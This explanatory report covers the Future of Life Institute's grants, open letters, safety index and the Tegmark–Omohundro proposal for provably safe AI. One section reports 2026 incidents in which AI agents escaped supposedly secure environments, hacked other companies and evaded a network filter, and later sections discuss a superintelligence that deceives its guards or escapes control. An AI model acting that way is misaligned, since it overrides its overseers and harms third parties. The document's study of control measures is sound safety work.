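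According to FLI figures quoted in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers by April 2017, and recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures are weak evidence of influence, since academics publish papers and go to workshops whoever funds them. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some applicants had described work they would have done anyway as safety research.

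That review was an attempt to separate the projects that depended on the competition from those that didn't. The reviewers judged four of the 37 especially likely to help the field grow. They thought nine more were promising and probably would not have happened otherwise. They therefore considered about a third of the awards clearly worthwhile. Eight others went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. In the reviewers' view, those people would quite likely have done similar work without the grants, and at least some of six policy projects might also have gone ahead without funding. The reviewers had little confidence in these judgements. Dewey, who made several of them, had helped to run the competition and had since moved to Open Philanthropy.

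A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. About eight projects won funding only because of Open Philanthropy's extra money, and the panel must have ranked others just below them. Since the two sets of proposals were nearly equal in quality, differences in what the applicants did over the next few years would give a fair idea of what a grant changed. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Open Philanthropy looked only at the funded projects, and found that six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year.

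Outside the grants, the clearest influence was on the US National Science Foundation. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor themselves. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had led the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on explainable AI, but had no evidence of a connection. Later researchers referred to the list of priorities too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, says that many of its proposals fit within the list, although the list was broad enough to cover most work on AI safety.

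Private funding grew quickly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell, more than four-fifths as much as FLI's whole first round. Open Philanthropy staff had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and the organisation wrote that it seemed to lead many prominent people to take the subject more seriously. Open Philanthropy named AI a priority two months after the conference, but it had already been studying global catastrophic risks, and rapid advances in AI would have attracted funders anyway. The letter and grants most likely brought this growth forward, perhaps by a year or two, and gave academics who were already curious a reason to start work on the subject.

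The letter and grants did less for cooperation between the AI companies. Eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. In 2026 Tegmark described four men as caught in a Greek tragedy. Three of them had supported safety research in 2015, when doing so required no sacrifice from their companies: Hassabis helped to organise the conference, Musk paid for the grants and Amodei helped to select the winners. All three went on to run competing AI companies.

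## What the later open letters and campaigns achieved

The January 2015 letter did not call for a halt to any work. Six months later, FLI helped to organise a letter that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. FLI's demands on AI in general grew stricter more slowly, from voluntary principles in 2017 to a six-month pause in 2023 and an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. These four later texts have drawn more than 200,000 signatures in total, but by December 2026 there was no treaty against autonomous weapons, no joint pause and no prohibition on superintelligence.

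### A ban on autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. This includes armed quadcopters that search for people who match a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets.

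The main argument was that autonomous weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They need no rare materials, so if one major power built them, others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". This is a good reason to want a ban, but it would be hard to enforce because an autonomous quadcopter may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

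Hawking, Musk, Tallinn and Price all signed the 2015 open letter on AI weapons, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The day after the launch, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed. A later copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives 20,171 signatures, about one in seven from researchers in the field. The total has since reached 34,378.

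### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 FLI brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. Rees, Tallinn and Price spoke or sat on panels, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) records.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting wanted to find out whether the field had a shared view of how to manage AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they condensed published reports on AI's benefits and dangers into a draft list of principles, surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles and sometimes produced several rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept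 only those with at least 90 per cent support.

Twenty-three principles passed the 90 per cent threshold. The threshold favoured wording that hardly anyone could object to, and the people who agreed were FLI's guests, not a random sample of the field. In an article excerpted by Stanford CIS as *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called it a standard-setting exercise in a field with "no cohesive identity".

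According to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that improve themselves need "strict safety and control measures". The last principle permits superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ideals and all of humanity. None of the 23 principles includes a deadline, a measurement or a penalty.

The page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, and its counter now stands at 5,720. Bengio, Rossi and Walsh signed. As with the research letter, signing did not necessarily mean full agreement. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed even though one principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about lost jobs and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill.

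A California resolution introduced in 2023 lists all 23 principles (text on LegiScan), but such resolutions are not legally binding. Competition between the companies grew anyway, and in 2023 FLI itself called it an "out-of-control race".

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Smaller models and products already on sale could continue.

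Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested measuring power by the computation used in a training run, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so other labs couldn't have known exactly where the limit was.

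No major lab paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI, the leading company, was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the absence of a larger OpenAI model that summer is not evidence that the letter worked. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. When the six months ran out, Aguirre complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

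### Why people signed it

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signatories that spring, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes mentioned in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that he "disagreed with almost every line" of it.

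They all believed that companies were releasing powerful AI too fast. Some wanted to push regulators to act or to alert the public. Others hoped to help developers who felt trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed that they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know.

The study was a course paper without peer review, three-quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute, and nearly all of the sample came from the first signatories or from MIT, so it can't show what all 31,810 signatories thought. But it does show that some prominent people signed for reasons other than the headline demand. By their standards, the letter should be judged on the attention and regulation it produced.

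In a September 2023 release, FLI claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and pointed to a stronger draft of the European AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote in the same release that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a political subject, and the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, so the order of events doesn't settle who was right. A more specific link is FLI's report that UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI faster. The letter probably sped up a debate that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made likely.

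### Complaints about the letter

Some of the first signatures were false. FLI said that someone had shared the letter before the embargo ended and that people had maliciously added names before its checks were ready. It then tightened its procedure and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The false names damaged the launch more than the final count. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, far above today's total, so their figure may include names that FLI had yet to verify.

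Critics also said that the letter fed hype about AI. FLI replied that GPT-4 was already competitive with people at many tasks, but conceded that it might be wrong about AGI. The systems of 2026 make FLI's view of technical progress look more accurate than its critics' view. FLI's reply doesn't address Galanos's suggestion that frightening publicity may help sell AI.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews the reaction to this letter and to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023. Almost all the critics complained that the two texts neglected harm AI was already doing. FLI answered that concerns about present and future harm are compatible and that it had supported rules on both. Its letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and it cited a paper on language models that Timnit Gebru had co-written. Other critics objected that company executives who could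 have paused were signing warnings instead. That is a fair criticism of the May statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, but none of the three had signed FLI's letter.

FLI told people who feared rivals would catch up that six months was too short for that. It was also too short for most of what FLI wanted done in the meantime, such as setting up new regulators, which FLI admitted would "undoubtedly take longer".

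### A prohibition with no end date

The next demand set conditions instead of a time limit. FLI launched a statement of about 30 words on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

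FLI had recruited signatories from well beyond computing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, the former American military chief Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It also lists two Nobel-winning physicists, Frank Wilczek and the astrophysicist John Mather. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the signatures of the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as part of an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

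Russell signed FLI's 30-word statement but wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could end. But FLI didn't say who would judge whether a scientific consensus existed or how much public support would count as strong, and a government would have to decide both before putting the statement into law.

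FLI also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, because a person can dislike the status quo without opposing superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of 2,407 Americans, 59 per cent had supported a pause. The questions differ, but the results offer little evidence that two years of campaigning had changed many people's opinions.

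The most serious objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. Aguirre proposes building limits on computing power into chips, which would gain a few years at best. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that countries might stop out of self-interest. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, a joint halt at 0 and losing control of its own system at −9. Racing is then worth more than the halt only if the government puts the chance of losing control below 10 per cent. A government that thinks the chance is higher has no reason to cheat, even in secret.

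This makes governments' beliefs more important than inspections, so campaigns could matter by changing those beliefs. But a single government that puts the chance at 1 per cent would still have a motive to cheat, and the others would need inspections to catch it. According to the paper, greater public concern would not necessarily change policy.

### Grading the companies

Since November 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also tried to pressure companies by grading them. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. FLI's staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. FLI averaged the grades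 and kept the individual ones confidential.

The results below come from the two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Scores follow the American scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
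| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Small differences in score mean little, as OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. The ranking also partly measures openness, because the four lowest-placed companies are the four that did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the ranking's framework did not suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify. This may explain a low mark for controlling access, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

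The reviewers do not work for the companies, but some have ties to FLI or its causes. Russell received one of FLI's first grants and advised on the pause letter. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which published a joint letter with FLI in 2023. David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. An organisation with no position on superintelligence might have chosen a panel that graded existential safety less harshly.

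One finding that depends less on the reviewers' opinions is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this its headline. The index has led companies to disclose more, since five leading companies answered its survey for the first time in 2025. But there is little sign that bad grades made companies keep their promises.

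### What stopped some training in 2026

A few weeks after that report, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. Agents from both had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

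OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, suspending most other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Two news agencies linked the pause to the behaviour of OpenAI's own systems. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent triggered it by evading a network filter on 20 September and consulting an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

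The timing also suggests that the incidents did more than the campaigns to bring about the pauses. Three years of letters had produced no pause, and then security failures produced several within about ten weeks. FLI had asked for a joint halt with outside verification, and the pauses should have looked more like that if the letters had been the main cause. Instead, each company acted alone and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The companies had also been loosening their promises to pause while the superintelligence statement was gathering signatures, which again suggests that the campaigns were not the main cause.

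Campaigners may still deserve some indirect credit. They had made a pause a familiar idea, and the employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July showed that it had support inside the companies. Reiner's point about cover could apply here, since stopping training is less embarrassing for a company if prominent scientists have been asking it to stop. Without a record of executives discussing the letters when they decided to stop, the fairest estimate is that campaigns had almost no part in the decisions and perhaps a small part in the companies' willingness to announce them.

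### Governments up to December 2026

American officials also delayed new models in 2026, but mainly over concerns about hacking and national security. The government barred Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). FLI had proposed in 2023 that developers should need a licence to release powerful systems. The 2026 delays show that a government can hold a model back, but they were improvised, and the White House later chose not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced AI.

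FLI had meanwhile broadened its campaign again. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the backing of teachers' and actors' unions and conservative Christian groups. It repeats the demand for a halt to superintelligence and also calls for off switches and criminal penalties for some executives, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Florida's governor produced the most definite official result that spring, though a much smaller one, by telling state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

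At the United Nations that September, national leaders called on countries to coordinate and pace AI development. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed this but asked for practical solutions. The weapons campaign was also still at an early stage. On 28 September FLI reported that ministers and UN officials had urged states to begin negotiations in November on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, eleven years after the Buenos Aires letter. The proposed talks would take place under a UN convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single government could block a treaty.

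Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), responded to the American midterm elections with a *Statement* (2026) headed "The pro-human movement is winning". Voters choose senators for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of support for FLI's demands. Two weeks later, on 18 November, FLI published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which attacked the pursuit of AI that can build itself. FLI's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first among the companies they assessed in July, with a D+ for existential safety.

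## How AI could be proven safe: the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal

FLI's 2025 statement said that superintelligence should not be built until scientists agree it is safe, but FLI did not say what evidence should persuade them. Tegmark proposes a mathematical proof that the system cannot do certain things, and Aguirre leaves open the possibility of using such a proof.

### From messy data to simple laws

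In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro trace their approach partly to "Intelligible Intelligence", a talk Tegmark gave at a leading AI conference in July 2018. Omohundro is the computer scientist whose argument about self-preservation Hawking had borrowed.

A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why it gives a particular answer. Tegmark wants to have a network learn a task from data, which networks do extremely well. Researchers, or another AI system, would then work out what it has learned and rewrite it as a formula or an ordinary program. People could read the result and perhaps prove things about it, so they would no longer need to trust the network.

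Physicists treat data in much the same way. Kepler spent four years and made about 40 failed attempts to fit the orbit of Mars before he found that it was an ellipse. Nobody then had to trust his instincts, because anyone could check the ellipse against new observations. Tegmark told the podcaster Lex Fridman that engineers are confident a rocket will reach the International Space Station because they understand Newton's laws, not because they have fired it repeatedly and corrected their aim. He hopes that people will one day be able to trust the AI systems that affect them in the same way.

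Tegmark does not expect this understanding to come first. In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he called it a fallacy that people must understand how their own intelligence works before they can build something smarter. He noted that people cross the Atlantic in aeroplanes, not mechanical birds. If he is right, developers could build a superintelligence that nobody understands, which makes his second stage urgent.

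### AI Feynman

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) automated symbolic regression, the kind of problem Kepler faced. The program receives a table of numbers and has to find the formula that produced it. Trying every possible formula soon becomes hopeless, because 15 symbols can form more than 500 billion strings of length ten. Many of these strings are meaningless, but a formula from a physics textbook may need a longer one.

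AI Feynman first makes the problem smaller by looking for properties that physical laws tend to have. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the force between two bodies depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program began with the units, which must be the same on both sides of an equation, so it could replace the nine quantities with six pure ratios, such as one mass divided by the other.

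Next the program trained a neural network to imitate the data, because it needed the force at points that were not in the table. When it added the same amount to two of the position ratios, the network's output hardly changed. This meant that only the difference between them mattered, so one quantity could replace the two ratios. A second pair behaved the same way, which left four quantities. The program then found that the formula was a product of two parts, one of which depended only on the masses, and solved each part separately. The final formula does not include the network, which the program used only to find it. The program tested the formula against the original data.

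Udrescu and Tegmark tried this on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with 100,000 rows of data for each. AI Feynman found all 100, while Eureqa, the best rival they knew of, found 71 (their conclusion gives 68). They had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, so 20 harder equations chosen after the tuning were a fairer test. AI Feynman found 18 of these and Eureqa found three. Of the two AI Feynman missed, one would have taken about two years of brute-force search and the other about 100 times the age of the universe.

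On a further set of formulas that other researchers had assembled rather arbitrarily, AI Feynman's score fell to 67 per cent, against 49 per cent for Eureqa. Udrescu and Tegmark explained that these formulas lacked the symmetries found in real physics. The method therefore works best if the world is simple in the ways physicists expect, and nobody knows whether the knowledge inside a language model is.

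All these equations were already known, and the data came from the equations themselves. The program could recover most of them when the data contained random errors of 0.01 per cent, but fewer than half with errors of 1 per cent. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, reported a version that typically tolerated errors orders of magnitude larger. Experts still have to prepare the data, and above all choose the coordinates, according to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025). This is difficult, since Kepler's ellipse appears only when Mars is plotted as seen from the Sun.

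### Turning small networks into programs

A formula has no memory or loops, so it can't describe most of what software does. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole programs. Tegmark was the senior author, and Tallinn helped fund the work. The paper's method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. It trains the smallest one that performs a task perfectly, then works out how that network does it.

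Binary addition shows how this works. The researchers recorded 10,000 states of the trained network's memory and found that they fell into four tight clusters. Two bits (digits that are 0 or 1) have four possible combinations, so the network was apparently storing two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching the clusters to pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit was the current digit of the answer, and the other was whether to carry a 1. The network had learned the same method that children learn at school, and MIPS wrote it out in about ten lines of Python.

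Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding up the last five numbers or tracking an object that moves under gravity. MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given examples and three attempts at each task. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not, so the two together solved 43. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, so the more lasting result is that MIPS found its programs without learning from any code written by people.

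But the networks were tiny. None needed more than 81 numbers for its memory, and the researchers had left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS also failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity rather than in separate clusters, as one did when finding the most common number in a list. Michaud and colleagues called their work a modest first attempt and hoped to extend it to transformers, the networks behind chatbots. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a related idea to attention, a main component of transformers.

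### Why a superintelligence could not cheat a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their 2023 proposal between these two results. Its central claim is that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. A superintelligence might talk its way past a guard or find a flaw that every tester had missed, but it could not make two plus two equal five. If people can prove that a given machine cannot carry out a harmful act, its intelligence and goals no longer matter.

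Tegmark and Omohundro contrast proof with testing, which can reveal that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. They also think that training a model to prefer good behaviour, as AI companies do, is valuable but not enough. An opponent needs to find only one request that brings out the bad behaviour, and anyone can retrain a model that is free to download.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could trust a proof of safety even if it were too long for them to follow and written by an untrustworthy AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Each step in a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it line by line. One such checker, for a mathematical language called Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. The checker rejects any step that breaks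 the rules, so a dishonest AI cannot get an invalid proof accepted. People have to understand the checker and the statement being proved, but not the proof or the AI that wrote it.

Finding the proof means searching through possible strings, whose number grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to get better at this partly by dividing the work. If a proof consisted of 40 yes-or-no choices, the AI would have about a trillion combinations to try. If it could split the proof into two independent halves of 20 choices each, it would have only about two million. They saw signs of progress in 2023. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and a Meta system had proved 82.6 per cent in 2022.

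### Four tasks and a small example

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proven software into four tasks. Michaud and colleagues carried out all four for a binary adder, although people did much of the work that the proposal would give to AI.

| Task | Who does it in the proposal | Who did it for the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithm | AI, by learning from data | A recurrent network |
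| Write the specification | People, with help from AI | People |
| Write the code | AI | MIPS |
| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | People, with an automated prover |

The program adds two binary numbers column by column, from right to left. In each column it adds the two digits and any 1 carried from the previous column. It writes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and carries a 1 if the total is more than one. To add 6 (110) and 3 (011), it writes 1 in the first column, writes 0 and carries 1 in each of the next two, and then writes the last carried 1. The answer is 1001, which is 9.

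The researchers translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Their formal specification requires the output to equal Dafny's own sum of the two inputs whenever both have exactly ten bits. They also had to supply a statement that stays true throughout the calculation, namely that the carried digit and all the digits written so far are correct. Dafny confirmed that this statement holds before the first column, that working through any column keeps it true, and that the specification follows once the program has finished the tenth column.

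There are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could have tried them all. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years. An argument that goes column by column works as well for 64 columns as for ten. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that the proof covered any numbers, but the published code covers only ten bits.

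Even a specification this small can differ from what a user wants. If someone adds 1 to 1,023, the largest ten-bit number, the program returns 0, because 1,024 needs an eleventh bit. Dafny's ten-bit addition also returns 0, so the program meets its specification and the proof is correct, but a user who expected ordinary arithmetic would get the wrong answer. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification even when AI does everything else.

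Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code for the third task. A language model could write it directly, as many already do. But a system that could turn everything it knew into code might already be an AGI, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a separate AI could study the model's network from the outside, as MIPS does. Tegmark seems to have become more open to the first approach since then. In the abstract of a talk published in September, *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) looks forward to AI systems that export their own learned algorithms into formally verified code, much as people can write down what they know.

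### Hardware that demands a proof

Proving that a program is safe does not protect anyone if a criminal can run a different program, so Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that act only when given such a proof. They use four terms for the parts of this scheme.

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for simpler guarantees, for example that a program never mistakes one type of data for another.
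- Provably compliant hardware is hardware that is proven to meet its own specification. A chip of this kind might run only proof-carrying code.
- A provable contract is a rule built into secure hardware, which checks that a physical action meets a formal specification before allowing it. A drone with such a contract could not take off until the check had succeeded.
- A provable meta-contract governs how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by setting out a voting procedure. At the highest level, it might contain basic human values that every contract has to respect.

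The term "contract" comes from blockchains, where a "smart contract" is a program that makes a payment automatically once certain conditions hold. The payment cannot happen in any other way, so nobody has to threaten to sue. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the same guarantee into physical machines. They write that such hardware would be like the laws of physics to the software inside it, and that running a forbidden program on it would be as impossible as running a perpetual-motion machine in our universe.

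Some of the parts already exist. Apple's chips have a separate, protected area for secret keys, and some security devices erase their keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro would add chip controls like those in Aguirre's plan. One of these, which they credit to him, is a steady supply of digital tokens that a regulator could cut off to shut down an AI system.

### A DNA synthesis machine

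Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists ask an AGI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They would place a barrier at every stage. The AI could produce only designs proven safe for people, and the data centre's chips would not run uncertified AI. The laboratory's DNA synthesis machine, which makes DNA from a sequence of letters in a computer file, would not operate without a proof, and neither would the drones. The attack would fail if any one of these barriers held.

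A simple specification might let the machine make the DNA in an order only if a licensed laboratory has signed the order and no stretch of 50 letters in the DNA matches a sequence on the list of dangerous pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro do not write a specification for the machine themselves.

The manufacturer's AI would write the control software along with a proof that the software obeys this rule for every possible order, including orders designed to make it fail. A small checker on a protected chip would verify the proof once, at installation. For each order after that, the software would check the signature and compare the sequence with the list, and the chip would switch on the pumps only if both checks succeeded. An attacker who replaced the software would have to supply a valid proof for the replacement, and no such proof can exist for software that breaks the rule. If the attacker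 opened the case, sensors would detect this and the chip would erase the keys it needs to operate.

Scientists will discover new pathogens, so someone has to be able to change the list. A meta-contract could require signatures from, say, two-thirds of a panel of national regulators, which would stop an AI from changing the list by bribing or deceiving one official.

The rule is easy to specify because it only compares strings of letters, but the proof would not show that the list is complete. Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger demand, for a proof that a design is safe for people. That would require a mathematical description of what a new virus does in the human body.

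### What the argument assumes

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorems. It implies that any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if no proof of a system's safety exists, the system is unsafe in some situation that fits the assumptions, and a capable enough enemy might find that situation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a proof will be short enough to find, or that the assumptions are true of the real world.

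The plan also relies on AI becoming good enough at writing software and proving it correct before anyone builds an AGI that escapes control. When the paper came out, large programs that had been proven correct were rare and had taken people years. Tegmark and Omohundro's main example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which they said had required "gargantuan effort".

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the powerful AI systems people actually use will mostly not be neural networks, an assumption they themselves call controversial. Language models look too messy inside to verify easily, so they expect neural networks to discover knowledge and ordinary programs to apply it. In their view, networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and once the learning is over, other software can do the same work just as efficiently. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark added that most of a language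 model's roughly trillion parameters probably store facts rather than algorithms. Developers could move the facts into a database and try to prove things only about the much smaller part that does the reasoning. For now this is a hope, since his group has extracted complete programs only from networks that are tiny by comparison.

People must also be able to say precisely what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet write "don't harm humans" as a formal specification. They would begin with rules that are easy to state, such as "nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials". They argue that even these would make AI much safer by preventing the theft of powerful models.

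The largest assumption is political. The scheme needs a worldwide standard requiring every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks, because one country that sold unrestricted chips would give criminals and rival governments a way around it. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. They think the result would justify great expense, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when they estimate the world economy at $105 trillion a year. Governments would then regulate AI as they do medicines, much as Rees had suggested, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

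### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined Bengio, Russell and others in proposing a more general version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

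The specification and the proof checking are much the same as in the 2023 paper. The main difference is that the world model becomes a separate component that people can inspect and criticise. Tegmark and Omohundro had mostly left assumptions about the world inside their specifications and hardware models. For the synthesis machine, the world model would have to describe how a DNA sequence becomes a virus and how the virus spreads from person to person.

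The 2024 framework also gives a larger role to probabilistic guarantees, which Tegmark and Omohundro had listed as a problem for future research. These guarantees suit biology better than absolute proof does. A verifier might show, for example, that a given design has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of starting an epidemic, provided that the world model describes the virus correctly.

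## Whether proofs of safety can cover the physical world

A safety certificate under the 2024 framework holds only if its world model is correct. Engineers have proved properties of software for decades, but nobody has proved how a car, a drone or a DNA synthesis machine will behave in the physical world. Critics think this can't be done, at least not soon enough to matter. Defenders answer that an incomplete model can still support a useful guarantee.

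### What a proof about a Mars lander covered

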